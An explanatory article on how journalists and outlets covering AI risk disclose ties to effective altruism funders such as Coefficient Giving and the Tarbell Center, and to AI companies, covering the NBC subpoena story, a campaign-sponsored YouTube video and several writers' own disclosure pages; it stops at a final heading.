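# Disclosing effective altruism, funder and lab ties in AI risk journalism and commentary

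## Who pays for AI risk coverage and how ties are disclosed

Many journalists and commentators who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have ties to the people and organisations they cover. A philanthropy concerned about AI may pay a reporter's salary, or an AI company may fund a newsroom's fellowships. A columnist may be married to someone at an AI company, or belong to a movement that treats AI as a possible threat to humanity. Disclosing a tie lets readers decide how much it matters. Journalists, funders and AI companies disagree about which ties readers need to know about, and about whether a notice on a website is enough or each article should carry its own.

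Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Its donors give heavily to global health and farm animal welfare. Some members also treat catastrophic risk from AI as a priority because they think a disaster that large deserves attention even if it is unlikely. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Alexander Berger, who runs the philanthropy Coefficient Giving, gives the same reason for its early interest in AI: "a low probability, but a really big outcome".

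Coefficient Giving mainly directs donations from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away since 2011. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their donors, and older disclosures use that name. Smaller funders of work on AI risk include the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, also pays for reporters and has owned shares in the AI company Anthropic since 2024. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, so a donor who fears AI may also profit from it.

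### Four kinds of tie

Philanthropic grants to news outlets are often for purposes unrelated to AI. Open Philanthropy gave The Argument, a centre-left American outlet, $1 million in June 2025 for journalism on "abundance, progress, and economic growth", according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The Argument has since published an article arguing that people should be able to sue AI companies and a positive review of a book on AI as a threat to human survival. The grant is still a tie when The Argument writes about AI, because Open Philanthropy cares about the subject.

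AI companies also pay newsrooms directly, through grants, contracts and fellowships. In September 2026, OpenAI doubled its support for a programme of AI fellowships in local news. Werdmuller (2026), a former participant, welcomed the increase in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding*.

Personal ties, such as a partner's job, a former employer or shares in a company, need not involve payment for the writing itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who has written at length about AI risk, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025.

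Membership of a movement is harder to determine because there is no contract to point to. A columnist may have signed the pledge, popular among effective altruists, to give away a tenth of their income, and may go to the movement's conferences, without ever having received money from anyone in the field. People also disagree about who counts as a member. Berger told Smith that the EA label carries "a lot of baggage", that he still shares the goal behind it, and that many of his staff come from outside the movement.

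Philanthropic and company money may soon be harder to tell apart. Smith described Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expected it to become one of the two main channels for donations from newly rich AI company staff. Berger answered, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." If Smith is right about the donations, a reporter's grant from a philanthropy could be funded partly by wealth from Anthropic shares.

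### From donor to published story

Much of the argument over disclosure concerns the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a San Francisco nonprofit that funds reporting on AI. Cillian Crosson founded it in 2022. Its best-known programme is a fellowship that pays for reporters to work in established newsrooms. Readers can easily miss the ties because the money comes from Tarbell rather than the newsroom.

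Donors who fund AI risk coverage may attach a purpose to their grants. The Future of Life Institute's *Tarbell* (2025), a short grant record, lists $150,000 for Tarbell's grants to established journalists, to support "original reporting on current & future harms from AI". Open Philanthropy categorized an early grant for the Tarbell fellowship under its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". Neither purpose is an instruction about any story, but both donors clearly hoped for something more specific than better technology reporting.

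According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, applicants for 2027–28 take a work test and an interview with Tarbell before they meet any newsroom, so newsrooms choose from people Tarbell has already screened. Fellows spend three months on a full-time remote course in AI and journalism, which ends with a week-long summit, and then work as reporters in a newsroom for nine months, from September to May. Some stay for a second year. Pay ranges from $75,000 to $120,000 depending on experience and city, and from $115,000 to $135,000 for senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience.

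The host newsroom, which edits and publishes the fellow's work, gets a full-time reporter without having to fund the salary, a clear attraction in a shrinking industry. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME, MIT Technology Review and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism. A Washington Examiner review reported that NBC News took on a Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs in October 2025. The review also counted seven fellows in Tarbell's 2024 class and 16 in the next.

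Once a fellow is in place, Tarbell relies on an editorial firewall, a rule that a funder has no say over what reporters cover or how. Crosson told the Washington Examiner that fellows and their hosts have "complete autonomy from Tarbell". The firewall applies to the fellow's stories but not to the choice of fellow or the three-month course, which Tarbell controls. Tarbell's stated policy is to judge applicants on journalistic ability and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment".

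The story then appears under the host newsroom's name, two organisations away from the original donor. A link that runs through one or more other organisations is an indirect tie. The story may also mention the donor. According to a report quoted by Talking Biz News, this happened with an NBC News article that mentioned the Future of Life Institute, and NBC added a disclosure after OpenAI complained.

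Tarbell also makes small grants to reporters, supports senior writers through residencies, and publishes Transformer, its own outlet on AI. In October 2026 it added a much larger fund, which is to give newsrooms, media ventures and series at least $10 million by the end of 2027. The first money will go to an NPR reporting team and a podcast made with NPR. Tani (2026) broke the news in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* and described Tarbell as "close to the AI safety movement". *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists the fund's priorities, which include scrutiny of leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI incidents and policy, as well as labour markets and AI's "transformative potential". Recipients make their own editorial decisions.

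These grants give everyone who works at the funded desk or programme a tie to Tarbell, including reporters who never applied to it for anything. A fellowship creates a tie only for the fellow, whose biography can mention it.

### Where Tarbell's own money comes from

Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, keeps a public database of AI safety grants called Trace. The *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* entry in Trace lists $25,993,457 in income from 11 funders since 2022.

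| Donor | Number of grants | Total given (rounded) | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | $23.1 million | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn | 3 | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 1 | $0.6 million | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | 1 | $0.15 million | 0.6% |
| Seven smaller donors | 7 | $0.04 million | 0.2% |

The figures need two small corrections. First, the total still includes $28,650 from six donors that Tarbell returned in September 2026. Tarbell announced the refund on its Manifund fundraising page, saying it returned the money because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a leading EA donor. Second, the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* entry lists several donors missing from Trace, including the Casey & Family Foundation and the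 Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. Neither correction is likely to change the conclusion that Tarbell depends on one funder.

Press accounts have given much lower totals for Coefficient Giving, most likely because they were published earlier. Open Philanthropy's own site described an early grant of $575,000. The Longterm Wiki's copy of the same record, *Training for Good — Operating Costs and Tarbell Fellowship*, gives $999,000 after an update in February 2025. The formal recipient was Training for Good, which Crosson had co-founded earlier, so a search under Tarbell's name could miss the grant. Even the higher figure is only about 4% of what Trace now attributes to Coefficient Giving.

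Tarbell's plans also suggest that most of the money came late. In September 2025 it was seeking another $6.4 million and planned a $500,000 pilot of newsroom grants for 2026. About a year later it was promising newsrooms twenty times the pilot's budget. A funding total that was accurate in 2025 could easily be several times too small by the end of 2026.

The Future of Life Institute, the donor at issue in the NBC case, has supplied well under 1% of Tarbell's recorded income, though its share was larger at the time because the total was smaller. It gave the money for reporting grants, not fellows' salaries. A disclosure that names only the Future of Life Institute is accurate, but it leaves out the source of almost nine dollars in ten.

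### Two forms of disclosure

An article-level disclosure states a relevant tie in or beside the article itself. A standing disclosure lists a writer's or outlet's ties on a permanent page or in a biography, separate from any one article.

Someone who reads only one article learns from its disclosure that a particular tie exists and that the editors thought it relevant to the story. Article-level disclosures are short, rarely include amounts, and leave out ties the editors judged irrelevant.

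A reader learns nothing from a standing disclosure unless they look for it, but if they do, they may learn a great deal. Proof News' *Donors* page, for example, thanks funders by name, including Omidyar Network's technology programme and the search company DuckDuckGo. For a Tarbell fellow's story, the reader has to discover that the reporter is a fellow, probably from a biography on the host's site, and then find Tarbell's list of donors on a different site. That list has given amounts in bands. The Washington Examiner found the Future of Life Institute in the band from $100,000 to $1 million, which could mean a gift of $150,000 or $900,000.

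Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, a standing page, names Coefficient Giving as the main funder and promises to disclose the relationship in any story that reports on a funder or interviews someone who works for one. That promise would not cover a story about AI regulation that mentions no funder, even though Coefficient Giving has strong views on regulation.

### What existing standards require

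The Society of Professional Journalists, an American body, has the broadest rule. Under its code of ethics, as revised in 2014, journalists should avoid conflicts of interest, "real or perceived", and disclose those they cannot avoid. They should also avoid political and other outside activities that might compromise their impartiality. This is broad enough to cover all four kinds of tie, arguably including membership of a movement. But the code has no threshold for a conflict and no rule on where the disclosure should go.

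Nonprofit newsrooms have more precise rules, and these concern money. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* reproduces the standards of the Institute for Nonprofit News, an American association, under which members keep full authority over their content, maintain a firewall between coverage and "sources of all revenue", and give donors no right of review. The Examination's *Policies* follow the same standards and also require it to publicly name donors who give $5,000 or more. These rules cover philanthropic and corporate gifts but not a reporter's marriage or beliefs.

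The *Gift Acceptance Policy* of the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, went further on both forms of disclosure. The center promised to list every donor of $250 or more and to disclose the relationship whenever a story mentioned a funder. Even this strict rule would reveal few indirect ties. An outlet that lists its own donors might list Tarbell, but it doesn't have to list Tarbell's donors. If Tarbell pays the fellow directly, the outlet may have no gift to list.

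Large newsrooms tend to handle funding and personal ties internally. AP reviews each foundation's commitment to editorial independence before accepting its money, and insists on keeping control over its journalism. The New York Times's ethics handbook bars staff from owning shares in companies they regularly cover and requires them to tell their editors when a partner's or relative's activities could create a conflict. The editors then decide what to do and may never tell readers.

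Sometimes a newsroom decides that disclosure is not enough. PBS, the American public broadcaster, tells producers to avoid even the public perception that funders have influenced a programme. WNET, a public television station in New York, returned a gift from the Arnold Foundation to remove any such perception, less than three months after the series it paid for first aired, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The Tarbell fellowship could fail PBS's standard even if no one had influenced a story.

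Transformer's rules on personal links are unusually specific. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company, and must disclose the marriage when writing about its competitors or the wider industry. Staff may not own shares in companies they cover or in AI-focused funds. The rules exempt friendships. The editors also state a view for the whole publication, that AI might soon transform society and could pose risks on that scale. Readers therefore know the publication's outlook, but not whether a particular writer is an effective altruist.

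## The case for disclosing safety funding in every article

In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to nonprofits that had criticised it. NBC found at least seven such nonprofits, according to Futurism. OpenAI issued the subpoenas in its lawsuit with Elon Musk. The story covered accusations that OpenAI was trying to silence its opponents, including the Future of Life Institute. The institute also donated to Tarbell, which paid the reporter's salary.

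Max Tani (2025) reported in the Semafor article *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who paid for the story, not about the reporting. NBC then "quietly appended" a disclosure. The Washington Examiner paraphrased it as saying that Tarbell pays the fellow's salary and gets part of its funding from the Future of Life Institute. Neither outlet quoted NBC's wording or gave the date of the change, but NBC had added the disclosure by 7 December 2025, when Semafor published its article.

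OpenAI doesn't seem to have disputed any fact in the story, and it declined to comment to Tani. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, defended the subpoenas and, according to The Decoder, said they were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. OpenAI therefore had much the same suspicion about the nonprofits as about NBC's reporter, that someone with a stake was paying for the criticism.

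### How much the institute had given

The Future of Life Institute's $150,000 was a small share of Tarbell's income when the story ran. By then Tarbell had also received about $1 million from Open Philanthropy and $0.6 million from the EA Infrastructure Fund, so the institute's share can't have been above 9%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $783,000 of Jaan Tallinn's money for Tarbell, which would lower the institute's share to about 6%. The true figure was probably lower still, because Tarbell had 16 fellows that year on stipends of up to $70,000 and likely had other income.

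The institute's money was for reporting grants, not fellowships, so it is unlikely to have influenced the NBC story. But according to its Manifund page, Tarbell planned to give out $350,000 in reporting grants in 2025, and the institute's money could have covered about two-fifths of that. A reporter with one of those grants had a much closer tie to the institute than NBC's fellow did.

A small share of the funding weakens the suspicion that a donor steered the story, but it does less to weaken the complaint about disclosure, because the institute had a direct interest in how NBC told this story. The Center for Public Integrity's rule on disclosing funders named in a story applies to donations of any size.

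NBC's note may also have left out a larger tie, to Tallinn. The institute, which OpenAI complained about, is the only donor in the Examiner's paraphrase of the note. Tallinn's 2025 commitment to Tarbell, the reporter's funder, was five times the institute's grant. He was also supporting Encode, another nonprofit that OpenAI had subpoenaed. One funding round included recommendations that he give $783,000 to Tarbell and $516,000 to Encode.

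### Why an editorial firewall may not be enough

The critics' best argument starts with Tarbell's choice of fellows and doesn't depend on anyone having interfered with the NBC story. In its first year, the fellowship took seven of more than 950 applicants. When it advertised for its 2024 class on the Effective Altruism Forum, it described journalism as a career neglected by people who want to reduce risks from advanced AI. It hoped to build a community of journalists who could "focus the collective conversation on the most important risks from AI" and drive engagement with specific policy proposals.

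Tarbell's 2025 appeal to donors on Manifund was similar. It listed journalists' scepticism that AI could soon transform or endanger society as one reason newsrooms might fail to cover AI urgently enough. An organisation with these aims could easily end up preferring applicants who share its concerns, even if it tries to be fair. But the 2024 advertisement also asked for open-minded people who would pursue the truth of a story "even when it conflicts with prior beliefs". Only the records of rejected applicants could show whether Tarbell has turned away good reporters who worry less about AI.

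A funder can influence coverage through its choice of people and topics, which is called a selection effect. Suppose two equally good reporters apply for one fellowship. One wants to investigate AI companies' safety promises, and the other wants to write about AI in hospitals. If the funder picks the first, readers will get more stories about safety promises, even though both reporters are honest and nobody has told either what to write. An editorial firewall can't prevent this because it only applies after the funder has chosen.

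Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile account of Tarbell, extends the argument to grants for individual stories, which can be as large as $20,000. A panel judges the pitches, and Tarbell's own staff decide when the panel disagrees. Dossier calls this choice "editorial power of the most consequential sort". Host newsrooms partly offset Tarbell's influence over fellows. People at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company told Tani that fellows work under the newsroom's editors, who can turn down a story or assign a different one. But Tarbell still selects and trains the fellows.

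Readers could allow for a selection effect if they knew about it, much as they do when reading a think tank's report, but they often know very little. For example, TIME's online biography of Nikita Ostrovsky accurately describes the reporter as "currently supported by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism", but it tells readers who have never heard of Tarbell nothing about Coefficient Giving.

This is also why the critics' argument leads to a notice on every article. If Tarbell's choice of fellows affects coverage, it affects all of a fellow's stories about AI, including those that mention no donor. A rule like Transformer's, which requires a notice only when a funder appears in the story, would leave most of them without one.

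The timing of disclosure also matters. NBC added a note about Tarbell's donors only after OpenAI, the company it was investigating, had objected, which made an ordinary disclosure look like an admission. If NBC had included the note on the first day, OpenAI would have had much less to complain about. Low trust in the media makes the delay more damaging, because readers who already suspect a hidden agenda can point to the late note as evidence of one.

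Tani also worried about trust, but his advice went further than disclosure. Because so few people now trust the media, he suggested, newsrooms might hesitate to take on reporters whose salaries come from a group with its own ideological view of the subject. He still credited Tarbell fellows with newsworthy scoops, and noted that some of their work was positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

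Tani disclosed in his own article that Semafor had taken on a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. He didn't explain why. He also asked a leading thinker on ethics in nonprofit media for an opinion, but the person declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### What fellows have written about

If Tarbell's selection affects coverage, fellows' stories should differ from those of other AI reporters. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found AI safety and regulation among the most frequent topics. It described stories about chatbots and self-harm, data security, deepfakes, cheating, bigoted model output and the energy use of data centres, along with a handful about AI's benefits.

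The Examiner didn't report how many articles it had read or what share covered each topic. It also didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, so its review can't show that fellows write about AI's dangers more than others do. The Examiner itself pointed out that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives every AI reporter a reason to prefer bad news.

Many of these topics aren't distinctive of effective altruism either. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years documenting the movement's role in AI debates, excluded work on fairness, privacy and disinformation from her first estimate of effective altruist spending on AI risk, in Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic*. A better test would compare fellows with other reporters at the same newsrooms, and look separately at stories about catastrophic risk.

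Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several Tarbell journalists had contacted for articles, wrote on Manifund that they made fewer factual errors than most journalists and often asked critical questions. He was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time, so he was not a neutral source.

### From disclosure to accusations of propaganda

The critics argue that journalists should tell readers who funded the coverage. They also make a separate, stronger claim that the money has turned coverage of AI into propaganda.

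Weiss-Blatt made a version of the modest claim in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. She found that reporting on the rationalist and effective altruist movements rarely mentioned their biggest funders, including Moskovitz and Tallinn, and she thought audiences should hear about them. Her argument concerns what journalists report about the movements as well as what they disclose about themselves.

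She also estimated in Techdirt in December 2023 that the funding had totaled half a billion dollars since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy. Another summary put the total at $883 million. In a post on X, reproduced in the link collection *Test Information Space*, she explained that neither figure included $665 million from the Future of Life Institute. Adding it raised the totals to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, so it accounts for roughly half of the "more than $1 billion" that critics now cite.

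Most of that money had nothing to do with journalism. Weiss-Blatt's map covers hundreds of organisations, including university labs and policy groups. Tarbell's total recorded income up to late 2026 was about $26 million, which is less than 3% of $1 billion.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used her research to make the strong claim in November 2025. He argued that "propaganda money" from a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

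The poll is weak evidence for Sacks's claim, because China and the United States differ in many ways that could affect attitudes to AI, including their media, politics and recent economic growth. He would need evidence that funded coverage changed people's minds, for example that distrust grew most among those who had seen it.

Matthew Adelstein, a college student who writes a newsletter about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the movement was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggested. The groups on her map often use similar language, but that doesn't show that they coordinate. He also argued that the public mostly worries about cheating, bias and job loss, while the donors talk about human extinction. If he is right, the donors haven't had much success spreading their concerns. But Tarbell fellows have also written about cheating and bias, so funded journalism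 may have contributed to those worries.

Adelstein also argued that a risk doesn't become less serious because some wealthy people believe in it. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses AI risk because of who funds the research. It isn't an objection to disclosure, since someone can agree that the risk is serious and still want to know who paid for an article about it.

Dossier complains that readers scroll past the line crediting a Tarbell grant, which is an argument for a clearer notice. The same article calls Tarbell "an influence operation", while conceding that no public memo gives reporters orders. Its account of the grant panel is reasonable evidence of a selection effect. But Dossier doesn't name any stories that misled readers, which it would need to do to show that the coverage is propaganda.

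Several of the critics have interests of their own. OpenAI was the subject of the NBC story, and its president, Greg Brockman, was backing a $100 million super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections, along with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push*, reported that the super PAC would support AI-friendly politicians and align with Sacks's position on regulation. Sacks has a venture capital firm, Craft Ventures. In late 2025 the New York Times published a report on his business conflicts, which he disputed.

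Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, defended Sacks by calling the Times report "almost strategic sabotage", according to Gizmodo. Benioff also owns TIME, which has hosted four Tarbell fellows. TIME's readers would not learn about Benioff's interest in the technology industry from a notice about Tarbell's donors. The critics' interests don't invalidate their argument for disclosure, but that argument applies to them too.

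### A video paid for by a campaign group

Campaign groups also pay for commentary directly. In 2025 ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, sponsored *We've Lost Control of AI*, an episode of the YouTube science show SciShow presented by Hank Green. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the episode got 1.8 million views. All the videos on ControlAI's own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. This Week in Startups' *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex* names the Future of Life Institute among the other groups working with online creators.

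Viewers of the SciShow episode had some notice of ControlAI's involvement. According to the blog fromjason.xyz, which is very critical of the video, Green recommended ControlAI at the end, and the description invited viewers to sign up for its political campaigning tools. Forum commenter corbin also recalled seeing ControlAI credited in one of Green's videos. Neither quoted the credit, so it is unclear how clearly viewers were told that ControlAI had paid.

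The blogger's main objection was that "the video itself is the advertisement", whereas in an ordinary sponsorship a phone reviewer might interrupt a video to advertise a screen protector. According to YouTube's *Watching videos with branded content, sponsorships & endorsements*, a sponsor finances a video but generally doesn't have its message worked into the content, while an endorsement is a video made for an advertiser with a message that reflects the creator's own views. An episode about losing control of AI, funded by a group that campaigns on that issue, seems closer to an endorsement, even if Green believed every word. The blogger gives no evidence that ControlAI wrote or approved the script.

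Viewers may also learn little from a sponsor's name about what the sponsor wants. When Green read out a well-known statement on AI risk, he left out the word "extinction", according to fromjason.xyz. The description left it out too, though it appears in the first sentence of the ControlAI page that viewers could click through to. The blogger suspects that warnings like Green's help the largest AI companies by building support for rules that would shut out open-source competitors. Sacks, by contrast, sees such warnings as an attack on the industry. To judge which of them is right about who benefits from the money, a viewer would first need to know that ControlAI had paid and what it was campaigning for.

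## How funded journalists disclose, and their defence

Some journalists with ties to the AI safety field publish a detailed page about their income, some add a note to each relevant article, and others disclose their ties only in a short biography. Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist in Brooklyn, is a useful example because he has several kinds of tie and has published in many places. Readers learn more or less about these ties depending on where they find his work.

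Lovely writes Obsolete, a newsletter about the politics and economics of AI. In September 2026 he published a book of the same name about the AI industry's race to replace people and how to stop it. He has also written for TIME, The Guardian US, MIT Technology Review and the socialist magazine Jacobin. He writes on the newsletter's About page that his Jacobin cover story on AI circulated among the staff of several members of Congress.

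### What Garrison Lovely has told readers

In a 2024 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *What do socialism and effective altruism have in common?*, Lovely described himself as "pretty sold on the core ideas of Effective Altruism", though he thought the movement paid too little attention to why some people have so much money. Scene Wiki's *Garrison Lovely* quotes the blog Astral Codex Ten, which calls him "himself an effective altruist" and one of the movement's few committed socialists.

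Omidyar Network has supported Lovely as a Reporter in Residence, and JueYan Zhang partly funds his newsletter through the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The Civic Tech Field Guide lists the same fund among Tarbell's donors for 2024, so Lovely and Tarbell have shared a donor.

Readers could learn about these ties from Garrison Lovely's biographies, such as those published by TIME and Omidyar Network, or from the articles themselves. Two essays in his newsletter, Obsolete, dealt directly with effective altruism or AI risk: *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* (November 2023) and *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (December 2024).

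| Where | Omidyar residency | His link to EA | Other ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on EA and OpenAI's board, 2023 | Probably not yet begun | No | None |
| Podcast interview, June 2024 | Probably not yet begun | Yes, at length | Former job at McKinsey |
| Essay on AI doom and Big Tech, 2024 | Probably not yet begun | No | Former job at GiveDirectly |
| TIME author page | Yes | No | The newsletter, but not its grant |
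| Omidyar Network profile | Yes | No | The newsletter, but not its grant |
| Obsolete's About page, late 2026 | Yes, as a former post | No | The newsletter's grant |

The residency probably began in 2025 or later. In an older, undated introduction to the newsletter, Lovely called himself a freelance journalist and author and didn't mention the residency. He already listed TIME among his outlets, and his first article there is dated January 2025.

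TIME tells readers that Omidyar Network has supported Lovely, but not that Omidyar has owned shares in Anthropic since 2024. That would be useful context for his August 2026 TIME article about an OpenAI hack, because Anthropic and OpenAI are rivals. The author page also presents the residency as current, while Lovely calls himself a former resident on his own site.

None of the three biographies mentions effective altruism. Most newsroom rules wouldn't require it, because they are about money. But Lovely is open about his conclusions. In July 2026 he published a newsletter post headed "We Should Stop, Not Slow, Our Obsolescence", and TIME ran both of his articles in its Ideas section. Readers who know what a writer wants can allow for it, even if they don't know where the view came from.

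Lovely's former job at GiveDirectly is a weaker tie, since the charity sends cash to people in extreme poverty and doesn't work on AI. He mentioned his nearly two years there because he was raising money for the charity in the same post.

Lovely has also criticised another outlet for not disclosing a tie. In his 2023 essay, he replied to a Semafor article that partly blamed effective altruism for the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. The article cited Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, as an example of the movement's failings, but didn't mention that he had once been Semafor's largest outside investor, providing $10 million of the $25 million it raised before launch. Lovely pointed out that the article did disclose Bankman-Fried's backing of a prediction market used by effective altruists.

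The complaint was fair, but Lovely made a similar omission in Obsolete when he defended the movement against most of the blame without telling readers that he shared its core ideas. A $10 million investment is a clearer conflict than a belief, and attentive readers might have guessed his sympathies from his remark that he had "long felt" the movement should respect experience more. The complaint is the closest Lovely comes in these pieces to a position on disclosure, but it concerned an investor in a news company, so it doesn't show what he thinks a writer should disclose about a grant or a belief.

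### Judging claims on the evidence

In the 2024 essay, Lovely argued against the theory that technology companies spread fears of human extinction to promote their products or delay regulation. If the theory were right, he reasoned, the heads of the largest companies should be among those warning most loudly of extinction. He found that most of them dismissed the risk or avoided the subject. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had compared AI to a microwave oven. Among the leaders of the biggest firms at the time, only Elon Musk had stated the risk explicitly.

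Lovely then considered the objection that executives have too much at stake for their statements to be informative. He called this "a good instinct" but thought people could still learn from what they said and how it had changed over time. He added that "conflicts alone aren't discrediting" and that people should judge arguments and evidence on their merits. He was writing about people who warn about AI, not about his own funding, but the argument applies equally well to journalists.

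This defence works for most of the essay. Lovely quoted named executives, usually with a date and an outlet, and compiled longer extracts separately, so anyone who distrusted him could check. He had described Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as dismissing concerns about runaway AI. One reader replied with a February 2023 interview in which Nadella called it "a real problem" if it happened. The reader didn't need to know about Lovely's ties to find the interview.

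The argument works less well for anonymous sources. To support Lovely's view that the founders of AI companies were sincerely worried, Obsolete also quoted an unnamed employee at one of them, who claimed to have discussed the question with "basically everyone relevant in very private settings". Readers can't find out the employee's identity or interests, so they have to trust Lovely's judgement. That gives them more reason to want to know about his ties.

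In the 2023 essay, Lovely uses both kinds of evidence to dispute Semafor's claim that Adam D'Angelo, an OpenAI board member, had deep ties to effective altruism. He wrote that none of the long-time effective altruists he had asked thought so, but readers can't check this because he didn't name them. He also searched the movement's online forum, which anyone can do, and found 87 mentions of another board member, Helen Toner, 24 of Tasha McCauley and none of D'Angelo.

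Readers also can't tell from an article's evidence why the writer chose its subject or interviewees. In December 2025 Lovely announced an article for MIT Technology Review about why prominent people who warn about AI felt undeterred, for which he had interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others. The subject was newsworthy, and interviewing the people an article is about is ordinary reporting. But a writer who sympathised with them would be more likely to propose that article than one about researchers who had stopped worrying.

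Lovely's argument, like Adelstein's point about wealthy donors, is a reason not to dismiss funded work, but it doesn't justify leaving out who paid for it.

### The funders' defence

Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, made a similar argument after OpenAI complained to NBC News about the funding of its story on the company's subpoenas. In a statement to Tani, he called it "telling" that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. An executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

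Crosson's point doesn't settle the complaint about disclosure, though. NBC added a note, which suggests that its editors saw some merit in the complaint.

The funders' main defence is the editorial firewall. Crosson told Tani that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of TIME, likewise said the donor has no involvement in coverage decisions.

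Bajekal also defended Coefficient Giving's belief that AI could greatly speed up science and economic growth but could also pose unprecedented risks, calling it "a common-sense view". If most people hold that view, a donor who shares it is hardly promoting an ideology. But people who agree that AI has risks still disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how far governments should go to prevent one, and funded coverage might lean one way on those questions.

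*Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Crosson was describing two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell's work and the other between Tarbell and the newsrooms it funds. A donor who wanted to change a story would have to get past both, and then past the newsroom's own editors. Tani, who had doubts about the whole arrangement, didn't report any case of a donor or Tarbell changing a story.

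Outsiders mostly have to rely on funders' and newsrooms' assurances that the firewalls hold. Even if the firewalls do hold, a newsroom that wants another grant has some reason to please Tarbell, and that reason gets stronger as the grants get larger. Tarbell's earlier grants ranged from $1,000 to $20,000, while the new fund plans to give between $50,000 and $500,000, and possibly millions to selected projects.

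Tarbell itself names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose the support they receive. This leaves much of the decision to the newsroom, which may put a line in a biography rather than a note on the article.

Crosson told Semafor that the larger fund would let Tarbell support a wider range of perspectives. A wider range would address worries about a selection effect better than a firewall would. According to Roush, newsrooms have until 11 December 2026 to apply in the current round, so it is too early to tell whether Tarbell will fund teams that doubt AI is very dangerous.

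### Listing every source of income

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has one of the most thorough standing disclosures. His *Disclosure Statement*, in the version dated 8 January 2026, lists all the financial support he has received since the start of 2008, including about $1,100 he earned as a Lyft driver in 2022. The newsletter has no outside donors or investors and has supplied more than 90% of his income since the start of 2024.

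Some of the older entries could matter to readers of an AI newsletter. Around half of Lee's income in 2010 came from an engineering internship at Google. In 2014 his brother sold a startup to Google and gave him part of the proceeds. Lee was also an adjunct scholar at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, until 2013. He owns shares in three companies, including Vox Media, and promises not to cover them while he holds the shares.

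Readers who find this page can be fairly sure that no philanthropy or AI company pays for the newsletter. The page is about money, so it doesn't cover Lee's friendships or his beliefs about AI risk. Lee also doesn't promise there to mention a tie again in articles where it's relevant, so someone who reads only an article about Google might not learn about the internship or his brother's sale.

Lee's list also makes the gaps in Lovely's easier to see. Obsolete names its donor but gives no amount or share of income, so Zhang's grant could cover a tenth of the newsletter's costs or nearly all of them.

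Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, added a list of his income and sponsors to his site (Willison, 2025). He wrote that he takes no payment for covering particular topics and promised that, if this changes, he will disclose it both on the list and in the post itself. He called his credibility one of his "most valuable assets", so writers may also have selfish reasons to disclose.

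### Transformer's call for Jensen Huang to resign

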